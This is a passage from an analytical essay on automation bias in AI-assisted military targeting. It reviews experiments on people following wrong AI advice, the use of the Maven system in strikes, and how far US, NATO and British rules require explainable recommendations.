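The West Point study of cadets identifying aircraft repeated an earlier, much larger experiment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had the same time limits and option to switch answers as the cadets. Each person had five practice rounds with feedback and then judged ten aircraft. The advice was right or wrong at random.

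People switched in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. For AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% at the peak and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, the estimated decline at high levels of background is based on relatively few people, because three quarters of participants scored about 0.31 or less on the index of AI background, where the highest score was 0.86.

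As in the West Point study, these rates include people who switched to the right answer. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely above the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Someone who can only guess loses no accuracy, on average, by following advice that is right half the time.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians of similar age and education, but they also identified more of the practice aircraft correctly (77% against 52%). Although Kahn and colleagues adjust for individual differences, some of the cadets' advantage may come from recognising aircraft better, not from understanding AI better. A Maven reviewer who knows what a naval barracks looks like from above has a similar advantage.

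People were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to AI advice in harder rounds. Difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

Like the cadets, participants in the experiment learned only how extensively the adviser had been tested, and saw no reasons for its advice. The results show how people treat a recommendation given without reasons, which is relevant to a hurried reviewer, but they don't show whether dates and sources would help. To test this, researchers could give reviewers 40 target folders, four of which rely on outdated entries. Half the reviewers would see the date of every item, and each group would work at two minutes per folder and then at ten. The researchers would count how many outdated targets each group approved and how many sound ones it rejected.

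*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) states that people accept automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when these are demonstrably incorrect. That is much higher than the West Point estimate of 8.3% for switching to wrong advice, but it may include people who had already made the same mistake before seeing the recommendation. Nobody should apply either figure to Maven without a test. The paper's proposal that commanders record their reasoning is more useful, because an inquiry could compare that record with what was on the screen.

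### The case for speed and the case against

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Officials told the Los Angeles Times that planners wanted to use speed on the first day to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Destroying a missile launcher sooner gives it less time to fire. Maven may also greatly reduce the number of staff needed. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

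Software that assembles in minutes what used to take hours could make strikes safer, because staff can spend the time saved on checking. According to the officials, that did not happen in February, because the order for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalising targets.

Feldstein argues that leaders have confused the number of strikes with progress towards victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking US forces in late November. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He says AI that copies existing procedures can make the same error faster, and he thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

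Shabibi goes further and links the introduction of Maven in Somalia to increased civilian harm. The number of US strikes that used Maven's algorithms is classified, so any increase after its introduction could have other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes. The investigation's weaker conclusion, that it found no evidence of reduced harm, is easier to defend.

Much of this disagreement depends on the type of target. A mobile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, and people can die if the check is slow. The building in Minab was a fixed site, and signs that it was a school had been visible in satellite images for about nine years, so it could have been checked well before the last days of February. An armed force that wants to strike 1,000 fixed sites in a day can check their records in the months before and keep its hurried reviews for targets that move.

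### What the rules require of an explanation

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Operators must be able to understand the interface easily, see the system's status and know how to switch functions on and off. But the directive applies to weapon systems, and software that only proposes targets for people to approve appears to fall outside it, so Maven can influence thousands of strikes without having to meet those interface requirements.

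The five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 cover such software. One of them, traceability, requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation be open to audit. NATO's 2021 principles include "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. Use of Maven had spread to the alliance by 2025, according to International Business Times.

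British policy is the most specific about interfaces. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs appropriately, and requires designers to build the means of understanding into the system. A November 2024 directive, JSP 936, requires defence teams to put the policy's principles into practice.

All of these texts depend heavily on how readers interpret the word "appropriate". A system could have excellent documentation for auditors and still not show a reviewer the date of the evidence for targeting a building. None of the principles requires each recommendation to show its sources, their age, the evidence against it and which checks have not been done.

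International texts have focused more on the user. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is not legally binding, but nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. In May 2025, a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons included measures against automation bias in its draft text.

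The main American changes in 2026 concerned adoption. In January, Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy. A memo in March made Maven a programme of record, which gives it long-term status and more secure funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm. The draft defence bills would address the lack of a public account by requiring the release of reports on such cases, but these reports would come after the strike.

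The next Maven contract could require the system to show the source and date of every item, even without a new directive. Lewis told O'Connor that military AI tools lack features to prevent civilian harm because militaries rarely ask for them.
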